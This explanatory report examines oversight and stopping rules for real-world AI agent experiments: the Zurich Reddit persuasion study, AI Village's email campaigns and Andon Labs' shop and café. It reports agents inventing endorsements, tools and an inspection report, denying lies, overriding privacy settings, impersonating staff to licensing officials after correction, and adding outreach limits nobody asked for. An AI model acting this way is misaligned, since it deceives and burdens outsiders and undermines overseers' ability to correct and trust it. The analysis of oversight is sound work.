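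Only the researchers could have stopped the whole experiment. Reddit could ban accounts one at a time, but its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company did not know about the experiment. The moderators could have removed the comments if they had known which ones to remove. The experiment had already ended when the researchers wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, according to the chronology given by Jaidka and Ahmed, although they also describe it as "halted" after a backlash. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) gives the same order of events. The backlash stopped only the publication of the results.

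### Disclosure and sanctions

The moderators learned of the experiment from that message, which the researchers sent as a planned disclosure step. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university for an apology, an internal review and help in preventing publication. They waited until April 26 to tell members, to give the university time to respond. The members found out 40 days after the moderators did, and more than five months after the first comments.

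The university issued the principal investigator a formal warning. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. It did not promise to monitor studies once they were running, so the new policy covers only the decision to start a study.

The committee told the moderators that it had no legal authority to block publication, and the university argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. Within days of the announcement, the researchers decided on their own not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing "formal legal demands". Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told SWI swissinfo.ch that she did not know whether the university or individual researchers had conducted the study. She had to settle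 this before deciding whom to investigate, and it would have been much easier to settle before the experiment began.

### What binding research rules would add

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects, gives ethics boards powers that the Zurich committee lacked. A board can refuse to approve a study or require changes to it. Researchers need the board's agreement before they change an approved study, unless the change is necessary to remove an immediate hazard to the subjects. They can therefore stop a dangerous procedure without waiting for the board to meet.

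The board can also suspend or terminate its approval if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm or if the researchers are not following its requirements. The second ground requires no evidence of harm. Under such a rule, the board could have suspended the Zurich study the day it heard of an unapproved switch to profiling users.

Boards learn of problems mainly through required reports. Institutions must have written procedures for promptly reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others". The US Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the rule, applies this to events that are unexpected, at least possibly related to the research, and a sign that it is riskier than people had thought. Its guidance recommends telling the board about serious adverse events of this kind within a week and about other problems within two weeks. The words "or others" matter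 for agent experiments because they make the duty cover risks to people who are not being studied.

This system still depends heavily on the researchers. They decide whether something counts as a problem, and in a covert study only they know there is anything to report. Boards must review riskier studies at least once a year, but the current rule generally drops that requirement for minimal-risk studies that qualify for expedited review. Either way, a four-month experiment could finish before any scheduled check. The rule does require monitoring the data for safety "when appropriate", so a board can demand weekly reports or an independent monitor, but it has to think of this at the start.

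Most agent field experiments fall outside the Common Rule. It covers research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, and some universities choose to apply it to the rest of their work. A company testing its own product with its own money is generally exempt, although drug and device trials come under separate rules. In 2012, as The Atlantic recounts, Facebook altered what users saw in their feeds for a week to test whether this changed what they posted. The journal that published the results later noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. A hobbyist who runs an agent from home usually has no ethics board to apply to.

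Even a university's agent experiment may fall outside the rule. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge, which excludes many demonstrations. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom the researcher obtains information. If a university ran the charity sale described earlier and recorded only the agent's behaviour, the stallholders might not count as subjects, even though they could lose their $10.

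### The case for the study and the objections to it

The researchers argued that the study did little harm, that its subject mattered greatly to society, and that telling people would have spoiled it. People who know that someone may be trying to persuade them behave differently, and real propagandists give no warning. This last argument has some force, because the Common Rule lets a board waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the research could not practicably be done without the waiver.

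The claim of little harm is weaker, because the researchers could not ask the people they deceived how they felt. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) quotes the bioethicist Samia Hurst, who holds that participants must be told about risks, even low ones. The moderators also said the experiment harmed the community as well as individuals, since members came to the forum to talk to people. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told The Washington Post that he felt violated, although he thought the researchers were well-meaning.

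The moderators also disputed the value of the study, noting that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method avoids experimenting on members, but it cannot show how they would respond in a live conversation. A later experiment tested live conversations with people who had agreed to take part. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot that covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, but not which topic or when. The effect was about a tenth as large as that of one openly persuasive conversation. The experiment does not fully replace the Zurich design, because it used a private chatbot rather than a public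 forum and the researchers list the participants' awareness as a limitation. But it shows that people can agree to limited deception and remain free to leave the study.

The moderators objected mainly to the study being started at all. They would have refused permission, and they considered even a well-designed study of this kind unethical, so no stopping rule could have resolved their objection. Monitoring, such as an interim review in January, could not have caught the harm they cared about most either, because members noticed nothing wrong at the time and began to feel betrayed only when they learned about the experiment.

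Even someone who thinks the study was justified has to say when it should have ended. A restriction on first-person claims, for instance, would have stopped the AI from posing as survivors and counsellors while letting it continue to argue. It would also have made the results more useful by addressing Munger's objection that the study cannot separate the effect of good arguments from that of compelling lies.

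The results could also have justified stopping early. The draft reports that personalised comments won deltas on 18 percent of posts and generic ones on 17 percent, a gap far too small for a study of this size to confirm. The researchers could have ended the profiling for futility after an interim analysis. The trained model managed 9 percent, and human commenters about 3 percent. At the AI's average rate, 50 usable posts would have produced about seven deltas. If the AI had been only as persuasive as the human commenters, the chance of seven or more would have been below 0.001, the Haybittle-Peto threshold for stopping early.

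The researchers discarded more than half of the posts they commented on because the posts were later deleted, so they would have needed to comment on about 110 to get 50 usable ones. They had commented on 1,061 when they wrote the draft, which described the experiment as "still ongoing". More data would have made the estimate more precise but could not have corrected for the deleted posts, a problem Munger considers serious enough to explain the whole effect.

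## AI Village: a contact rule written after complaints

The Zurich researchers kept their experiment secret, so nobody outside the team could object while it ran. By contrast, anyone can watch the agents in AI Village, described earlier, or replay their work later. Sage, the American nonprofit behind AI Digest, gives each model a computer, a Google account with email, and an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its staff set the agents a new goal most weeks. In December 2025, strangers complained about emails from the agents, and the staff responded with a rule about whom the agents could contact.

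### The autumn campaigns

In October 2025 the staff asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents built a web page to help people check whether they qualified for benefits, then emailed charities to promote it. In November, with a new goal, they promoted a puzzle game to games journalists and podcast hosts. AI Digest reported that four agents running Anthropic's Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most contained errors or falsehoods. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

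The worst falsehoods concerned Heifer International, a charity that had turned down the benefits tool in separate replies to two agents. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The claim grew as the agents repeated it. Asterisk quotes a later version in which Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Claude Opus 4.1 told other charities that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, even though its memory notes recorded both the refusal and the supposed endorsement. This counts as a lie even under the narrower definition, because the agent had access to the contrary evidence at every turn.

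Most of the agents wrote accurate emails at the start of the puzzle campaign, but after five to ten emails they began making up testimonials, user numbers and teachers who used the game in class. A reviewer who read only the first few emails would probably have approved the campaign.

### The kindness emails

On Monday, December 22, Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, asked ten agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The day-by-day account in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) was written by a language model and carries a warning that it may contain errors. According to this account, the agents focused on proving that they had sent each email, for instance by checking the Sent folder. They had counted 118 acts by Christmas Eve and 157 by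 Christmas Day, but had only one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business, so most of these acts did not meet Binksmith's condition.

In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed part of Christmas Day from the project's logs. In half an hour, Claude Opus 4.5 sent thank-you emails to the famous programmers Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike. It found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email even if their profile hides it.

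Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, posted a furious public protest against the email and the AI industry. Van Rossum, creator of Python, replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, another well-known programmer, wrote that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked the agent to confirm that it had raised the matter with the others.

The AI-written account appears to misdate these two replies. In it, Opus finds them at 18:10 on Christmas Day, but the email to van Rossum went out at 18:28, according to Willison's logs. The account also quotes an agent saying the complaints supported Binksmith's "new policy", which began on December 26, so the agents probably read them that day.

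At 18:00 on December 26, as the agents' working day began, Binksmith told them not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Pike's screenshot shows that the email was about four hours old when he took it, by which time the agents' usual working day had ended. If they kept their normal hours, they did no work between his protest and the ban. The staff responded quickly to the protest, but the agents had been emailing strangers for about two months.

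### Earlier events that could have triggered a rule

In a reply that Willison published, Binksmith wrote that the staff had not "really grappled with" the agents' emailing until then, because the agents had emailed few people until recently. He conceded that the staff "probably should have made this prompt change sooner", at the point when the agents began emailing organisations about poverty. Several events could have served as a threshold for intervention.

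| Event | Rule that would have applied | Time before the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit blocks the agents' poverty campaign, and they switch to email | Pause when a platform blocks an agent | About two months |
| The agents email charities that never contacted them | Pause before the first unsolicited message to a stranger | About two months |
| Opus 4.1 claims an endorsement that its own notes contradict | Pause when an agent makes a claim it has evidence against | About two months |
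| Most of the 300 emails go to invented addresses | Pause when too many emails come back undelivered | Five to eight weeks |
| AI Digest publishes its findings on the emails | Set no goal that invites outreach until staff have agreed on limits | 35 days |
| An agent finds a way to recover hidden addresses | Pause when an agent gets around a privacy setting | Two days |

The rule on undelivered emails would have been the easiest to apply, since mail systems usually report failed deliveries automatically and nobody has to decide what counts as a lie. In the autumn, most of the agents' intended recipients got no email because the agents were bad at finding real addresses. By December the agents had learned to find them, and the emails they kept sending reached real inboxes. An experimenter could have seen the problem in November by counting attempted emails, but would have seen little sign of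 it by counting only complaints or deliveries.

A threshold for false statements would have stopped the autumn campaigns but could have missed the December one. The email to Pike described his work accurately, but he was angry to receive it at all. Even a strict numerical limit on false emails therefore needs a separate rule on contacting strangers. Binksmith's choice of the poverty goal seems right for this reason. A rule on the first unsolicited message would have covered both episodes, and staff could have enforced it by checking the recipient list.

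By November 21, when AI Digest published its findings, the staff had counted the emails and read many of them, so they could no longer blame ignorance. Willison argues that the article focused on the agents' mistakes and missed the real problem, which was letting them email strangers without human review. A month later, the staff set a goal that rewarded the number of people the agents reached and didn't limit how they reached them.

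### The ban compared with a full stop

The December ban was closer to a correction than a restriction, because the staff changed the agents' instructions but left them their email accounts. Willison at first thought disabling the accounts would have been better. He then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a free account elsewhere, so the staff would still have had to tell the agents not to email people.

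The agents obeyed, then began preparing contributions to strangers' software projects, which volunteers would have had to review. Thirty-seven minutes after the first ban, Binksmith told them not to submit code or comments on GitHub either. The agents then wrote guides to kindness based on consent and built a web form where people could ask for help. They asked Binksmith to approve the form but did not get approval that day.

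The first ban left GitHub open, and the staff discovered this while ten agents were working. A pause would have given them time to list every channel that reached strangers. It would also have disrupted little, because thank-you notes create no outstanding commitments and the goal had only one day left. The staff could have ordered a pause, since the agents stop work every evening. But the ban, unlike a pause, let the staff see how the agents would respond, and the second message seems to have arrived before any contributions went out.

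The case for a pause was much stronger in the autumn. A ban on email would have prevented new false claims about Heifer, but someone would still have had to write to the charities to correct the earlier ones.

### Human approval and its exceptions

By June 2026 the staff had replaced the ban with a human approval system. Binksmith explains that before an agent contacts a person or posts on a website meant for people, it must submit the recipient and the message through a "request outreach approval" tool. The staff approve the request only if the message would provide "substantial value" to the recipient. They introduced the system because the agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents do not need approval to reply to someone who wrote to them first or to contact AI agents outside the project.

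A later version of the AI Village FAQ keeps the rule and both exceptions, but the agents' working day has doubled from four hours to eight. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, a post from late August 2026, reports 27 agents in the main group, up from just over 15 in June, and 11 more in a separate group open to the public. The rule therefore covers roughly three times as many agent-hours in the main group alone.

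The system depends on agents asking for approval. If the staff refuse a request, the software tells the agent not to send the message, but nothing in Binksmith's description suggests that it blocks the message. The agents do not always accept what people tell them. Asterisk describes them spending a day looking for a document they had imagined, and taking it as gaslighting when people told them it did not exist. The staff could check compliance by comparing each agent's sent messages with the approved requests.

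Complaints can also fail to reach the staff. Binksmith says the agents often don't read incoming email, so a reply of "Stop" may go unread. The agents can contact the staff through a helpdesk address, but the notice at the bottom of the email Pike received didn't include an address for doing so. It said that he was dealing with an AI system and that the project published conversations by default. The email also carried the name "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw several people blame Anthropic, which was not involved in running the experiment.

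The exception for contacting AI agents can also affect people. In March 2026 the staff asked the agents to meet AI agents outside the project. According to the AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), the project's agents had opened more than 20 issues within half an hour. Issues are public messages to a software project's maintainers, some of whom were presumably human. The number of messages agents post is another problem. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes a small blogging site for agents where Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

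A contact rule does little to make agents keep their promises, as an episode in August 2026 showed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the goal of making as much play money as possible on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. According to the AI-written profile in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it accepted a loan of 5,000 in play money and wrote on August 5 that it "absolutely" intended to repay. Two days later it refused, saying that repayment contradicted its goal, and bet that it would not repay.

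*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by a viewer of the project called floomf2653, traces the change to August 6. After somebody broke into Opus 4.6's Manifold account, another agent described users' requests for repayment as a coordinated "pressure campaign". Opus 4.6 then added an instruction to its memory to ignore all pressure over the loan. floomf2653 argues that after this, even offers that would have left Opus 4.6 better off had no chance of being accepted. That explanation fits the timing, though Opus 4.6 gave its goal as the reason. Having staff approve the first message to a lender would not have prevented any of this. The staff would have needed a separate limit on borrowing, and somebody with the authority to repay the loan.

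The project handled commitments better at a public event in San Francisco in June. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), the agents chose the venue, but Larissa Schiavo, an experienced event organiser, signed the rental agreement. A person would already have been responsible for the booking if the staff had stopped the agents that week.

### Observation and its cost to outsiders

Binksmith's three main reasons for intervening in a run are a technical fault, reasonable confusion about the setup, and a massive departure from the goal. The argument for restraint is that steering destroys what the researchers want to observe, because the record then reflects their judgement as well as the agent's. Tekofsky compares the project to anthropology in a real village, and *My pitch for the AI Village* calls it "kinda an anti-benchmark". If the staff had blocked the first email to a charity,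 they would not have seen a refusal turn into an endorsement as the agents passed it around.

The contact rule has already made some results harder to interpret. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models now set themselves stricter limits on outreach than their prompts require. One filled its memory with rules against bothering anyone, although its goal was outreach to other AI agents. But the prompts already discourage unsolicited contact, so nobody can tell how cautious these models would be without that instruction. The 2026 charity fundraiser has a similar problem. It raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to weaker interest from human followers, but the agents also had rules against approaching strangers in 2026, so the totals are a poor comparison of the models' abilities.

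Willison accepts that the experiment is an interesting test of what the models can do. But he objects that it takes time from people who had nothing to do with it, and he argues that only a human should decide to approach a stranger. Binksmith replied that the wasted time would be "pretty minimal", though lost time was not Pike's main complaint. Binksmith is probably right about the amount of time. If each of the 157 acts had been an email that took a minute to read, the recipients would have lost less than three hours in total. But the staff, who had chosen to take part, could have read the same emails beforehand in about the same time.

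Human review also preserves more of the research than the argument for restraint implies. Each approval request records whom the agent wanted to contact and what it wanted to write, so the staff could have found most of the autumn's falsehoods in unsent drafts. They would have lost the recipients' replies and what the agents did after receiving them, though volunteers could supply some replies. The prospect of review may also make agents write more carefully.

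Willison has the better argument about first contact with strangers, and the project has largely adopted his position. In May 2026, after reading about an AI-run café in Stockholm, Willison (2026) called for human operators to stay involved in all outbound actions that affect other people. AI Village does not go that far, since its agents can still promise anything without review to a person who writes to them first.

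## Andon Labs' vending machines, shop and café: lies, bad bargains and continued operation

The emails from AI Village's agents mostly wasted strangers' time and patience. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023, has AI agents run businesses, so their false statements and careless promises usually cost money too. Its first agents ran vending machines in company offices, where many customers enjoyed trying to break the experiment. In 2026 the company opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The agents there deal with job applicants, suppliers and officials who never agreed to take part.

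### Project Vend

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let Andon Labs put Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and took requests over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its email tool could not send real email, so its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Nearly everyone the agent could affect therefore worked for one of the two companies.

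The agent still made costly mistakes. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. After an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was on the staff, the agent announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On March 31, 2025, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after writing notes about an invented meeting in which security supposedly explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke.

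Anthropic says it does not know what triggered this or how the agent recovered, so nobody could have met a restart condition that required finding the cause. Andon Labs improved the agent's tools and continued the project. Continuing was reasonable because the agent's email reached nobody, but it would be much harder to defend with an agent that writes to the public.

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that a second phase added sites in New York and London, and that a better model and new tools largely ended the loss-making weeks. Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts and impostors. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* recounts that Wall Street Journal reporters later persuaded the AI agent running a similar machine to give away its entire stock.

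### How Andon Labs monitored the machines

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven machines, which had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. According to its *Safety Report* (2025), staff read almost every exchange with customers. They could not also read all the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to one another, so they gave much of that work to other language models.

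Some of these oversight models ran alongside the agents and reported obvious misconduct as it happened. To save money, they read the messages in short windows, which overlapped so that a boundary would not split an important exchange. With 20-message windows starting every 15 messages, for example, messages 16 to 20 would appear in both of the first two windows. But a model reading only the second window could not tell that message 30 contradicted message 3. To catch longer deceptions, staff periodically exported the full history in large overlapping chunks and had a reasoning model search it, though by then customers had already read what the agent had told them.

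Staff also set up a daily message asking the agents to reflect on their goals. The agents had a place for notes that they were told nobody else could see, but staff and the oversight models read the notes.

Human approval stopped more than monitoring did because it came before the action. A customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked one agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email to MIT proposing a licensing deal, but human review stopped it from being sent. Other people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed the agent only users' names, so the agent could not tell the two profiles apart. A person still had to complete each purchase, and nobody ordered the laptops. AI Village introduced human approval of outreach only after strangers had complained.

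An approval step works only if somebody is available to approve. Once, customers asked for refunds, which only staff could issue, and the staff did not respond. After about half an hour, the customers still had no refunds, and an agent acting as chief executive was filling its reasoning with talk of a "nuclear payment" apocalypse and creating pointless tasks.

### The Happy Hour

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a Happy Hour in which everything cost $1, including special orders. One customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, and the agent added it to his bill for $1. Another asked whether he could buy credit to use later, and the agent offered him $50 worth for $1.

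A customer whom Andon Labs calls Ben then asked for a thousand of these credits. The agent offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000. When Ben told it to redo the sum, it agreed to $50,000 of credit for the same price. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. After subtracting that and $13 for his other orders, it recorded that he had $48,987 left.

Somebody eventually asked the agent whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent identified this person as a "trusted advisor" called Craig, who was probably a customer. It sent Andon Labs an urgent alert that the promised goods would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40 and an account balance of about $1,001. It asked whether it should revise the pending orders to avoid insolvency, and the exchange with staff led it to cancel orders.

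The problem came to light because a person asked an ordinary question. Andon Labs does not report that the oversight models noticed anything. The models had instructions to look for clear misalignment and harmful content, and an over-generous sale may not have looked like either. A limit on outstanding commitments would have caught it, since a single Cybertruck costs many times what the business had in the bank.

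The alert was unreliable. It described Ben's $1,000 as a major cash injection, although the agent had let him pay with its own credit. If Ben never paid cash, the true balance may have been about $1. Anyone deciding whether to pause a run needs the balance from the bank, because the agent's figure may contain the same mistake that caused the trouble.

Cancelling the orders was sensible and probably did little harm. The customers worked in offices where people tried to trick the agents several times a day, and they are unlikely to have expected to get a truck for $1. A member of the public who had made plans around a more believable bargain would have a stronger complaint.

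### The invented purchasing tool

Axel, of Andon Labs, asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. The agent replied that a script logged into the company's account, filled the cart and left the final button for a person to press. It had no such script. Axel pointed this out and asked whether it was lying. The agent denied it and said the script ran on a separate server, where he would not see it. When he asked for details, it gave a name for the tool and a full list of inputs.

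Axel then told the agent that lying violated company policy. He warned that staff might replace its model, monitor it intensively, or shut it down temporarily or permanently. The agent thanked him and promised to stop preparing carts. In the same message it asked a card holder to buy an Apple Watch for $299.

The promise looked like compliance, but the agent had only agreed to stop doing something it had never done. Andon Labs does not report imposing any of the threatened penalties, and the agent went back to processing the order. There was a reasonable case for continuing, since a person still made every purchase and the false story does not seem to have cost anyone money. But the warning listed four very different responses without specifying which would follow or when. Staff also did not need a confession, because they had set up the agent's tools and could check the list themselves.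 They could have restricted the agent to answering questions until it described its tools correctly, a restart condition that takes a minute to test.

There is stronger evidence that another agent had reason to know its statements were false. Lukas, also of Andon Labs, asked an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for a vending machine's latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent noted in its reasoning that it did not have the file and could not send email. It then gave Lukas an invented link and a summary reporting no fire hazards, and told him it had emailed him the PDF.

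This reasoning comes very close to a stated intention to lie, which AI Digest had not seen in AI Village, and the reply meets the narrower test for a lie. Lukas was testing the agent, so the false report did no harm. If the agent had sent the report to an insurer or a fire inspector, someone might have left a real hazard unfixed.

### A shop and a café among strangers

Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Andon Café opened in Stockholm later that month under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Brooks (2026) reports in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* that the café had a starting budget of just over $21,000.

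Accounts of the shop differ on how much people control. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' operations team approves significant purchases, but it also quotes co-founder Lukas Petersson saying that, apart from the lease, the agent has "full autonomy". Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consults "the Board" when stuck. A reporter for SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), thought people had to rubber-stamp every decision. The agent's description is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with staff checking large payments and leaving most other decisions to the agent.

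Such a system would not have protected the job applicants. Luna advertised on Indeed, interviewed people by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. According to The Next Web, it did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked. It said that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because this might put off good candidates. A rule against false statements would not cover this omission. The experimenter would need a separate rule requiring disclosure in the advertisement, before anyone spent time applying.

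Customers lost time as well. In June two visitors from Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The clerk could not take cash or cards because nobody had authorised it. The visitors exchanged emails with the shop for about two weeks. During that time payment links failed and some messages got no reply, and when the mugs arrived they were broken.

The café's agent has made many mistakes with suppliers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, citing a May 4 post by Andon Labs, reports that the agent missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. It also placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods in 48 hours, which wasted $106 on delivery. An approval rule based on the size of each purchase could let all ten through, but counting each supplier's daily orders would have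 caught the problem by the second or third order.

Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes more of the company's post. When the agent got an order wrong, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it. The agent also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit, using an online form that did not require BankID, the electronic ID that many Swedish services use. It included a sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision, and the agent later got the permit.

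Willison considers these mistakes much worse than AI Village's unwanted thank-you email, because suppliers and police had to correct them. That seems right, since a programmer can delete an email but an official has to deal with a permit application. Any employee who had stood outside the café could also have easily caught the faulty sketch by comparing it with the street.

### Impersonation after a correction

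The café agent's most serious reported misconduct was impersonating Andon Labs employees in messages to the city's alcohol licensing department. PYMNTS reports that the agent wrote under one employee's name, reasoning that officials would respond faster to a human, and did so again under another employee's name after being told to stop.

The emails alone could have triggered a stopping rule, since the agent was not the person named in them. Using the two employees' names could also have harmed them, because officials might have held them to statements they never made. The agent had already been corrected, so correcting it again was an unconvincing response to the second offence.

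Nobody has established why it happened twice. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, told Brooks that the café's repeated ordering mistakes were probably due to the agent's limited context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Once an old order falls outside the window, the agent has no record of it. An instruction could disappear the same way, or the agent may have treated the correction as covering only the first colleague's name.

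The experimenter could have used the harness to keep the agent from deceiving another official, even if it forgot or misread the instruction. The email software could have added a fixed signature identifying the sender as an AI, and held any message signed with an employee's name until a person had read it.

Andon Labs had used stronger safeguards before. Claudius could not email outsiders, and human review stopped the message to MIT in 2025. In 2026 the café's agent emailed a public authority under two false names, so either nobody reviewed those emails before they were sent or a reviewer let them through. At least this safeguard had become less effective, even though the agents' mistakes now had more serious consequences.

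The company is openly sceptical of relying on human supervision, and its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, includes the claim that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." There is a serious argument for this view. With only seven vending machines, the agents already produced more text than staff could read, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests are likely to miss a bad one. But human approval stopped the email to MIT and the sale of the laptops. In 2025 Andon Labs planned to keep a person involved in high-stakes actions until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand manipulation. Letters to a licensing authority seem important enough to count as high-stakes, and there should be few enough of them for staff to read.

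### The dismissal and the company's standard

In August 2026, Lukas Petersson said that Andon Labs would step in if an agent made an illegal or unethical decision. He was discussing the dismissal of an employee at Andon Market, and he did not consider that decision illegal or unethical.

The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. Staff eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. Staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to SFGate, the employee had also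 left their post during shifts and charged snacks to the store's card.

Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) quotes the company as acknowledging that the agent "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision. This makes the human review less reassuring, because staff had also raised the question and guided the agent towards its answer. Nobody independent examined the case. The dismissal may well have been fair. Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner, and a co-worker told Pirate Wires that the employee had been unreliable.

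The episode also shows that the stated standard is a poor guide to what staff will do. They intervened because the agent was managing badly, although they thought its decision was neither illegal nor unethical. At the café, the agent impersonated colleagues to officials, which was plainly unethical and may have been illegal, yet the only response PYMNTS reports is the instruction that failed. If the standard applied there too, stepping in apparently meant correcting the agent.

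A written rule would also need to name the person who judges whether a decision is unethical, require that person to see important decisions before they take effect, and set a response for each kind of misconduct. Otherwise staff may apply the standard only to decisions that happen to reach them. Luna also came close to breaking labour law, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, and the reviewer would need to catch decisions like that one.

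Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. The company says it wants to expose failures before other businesses let agents operate unsupervised, and it has published many of its own agents' failures. The shop can serve both purposes, since an embarrassing mistake attracts attention and also provides a finding. This gives the company two reasons to let a run continue.

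### Whose money the agents lost

The reported losses have fallen mainly on Andon Labs. The Hustle reported in August that the shop was down $62,000 after four months, which would leave about $38,000 of the original $100,000. In September SFGate reported that the money was down to $60,000. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the company added money or one report confused the amount lost with the amount left. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month would come to $37,500, so if the rent came out of the agent's budget, a balance of $60,000 would mean everything else had a net cost of only $2,500.

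The café spent its money faster. When Brooks reported on May 11, it had taken more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left. Much of the money spent had gone on one-time setup costs. By November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

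Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes a large screen in the café that shows its revenue and balance in real time, so a threshold on losses would be easy to monitor. But a low balance is a poor reason to stop these runs, since Andon Labs chose to risk the money and says it never expected the shop to make a profit.

The balance also leaves out losses to outsiders, such as the time of suppliers and police, and it rises when a customer pays in advance. In the café's first two weeks, one customer paid $952 for 300 codes that people could exchange for coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Reported revenue for the period was about $4,659. If that figure includes these two payments, which total $1,269, more than a quarter of it was for things the café still had to provide.

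### Guaranteed pay and the harm of closing

The legal employer of the staff at both sites is Andon Labs, not an agent. Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's workers have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. In its launch post, the company added "For now" to its promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

Under this arrangement, Andon Labs still owes the wages if the agent wastes its budget or forgets to arrange a payment. A worker who has been treated unfairly can complain to the company or take it to court. The arrangement also makes it easier to stop an agent, because the company can pause it for a week and keep paying the baristas.

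But guaranteed pay does not protect workers' free time. The café's agent often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which Brooks describes as a workplace no-no in Sweden. One emergency order arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. The dismissal of the shop's employee also shows why the word "alone" matters in the company's promise. People made the final decision, but the employee's job still depended partly on the agent's judgement.

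Ending the run could do more damage than pausing it. A worker hired for the shop has no obvious role once it closes, and guaranteed pay helps only while the employment lasts. Workers at the shop seem divided about the agent. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes descriptions of working under an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting", but the employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called it the easiest job he had ever had. He would presumably rather have had a better manager than seen the shop close.

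The café's early deals show what Andon Labs would have had to settle if it had closed the business after two weeks.

| Commitment | Work left by an immediate closure |
|---|---|
| 300 prepaid coffees, sold for $952 | Refund about $3.17 for each unused code, and deal with people who received codes as gifts |
| A pastry named after a startup for three months, for $317 | Refund most of the fee |
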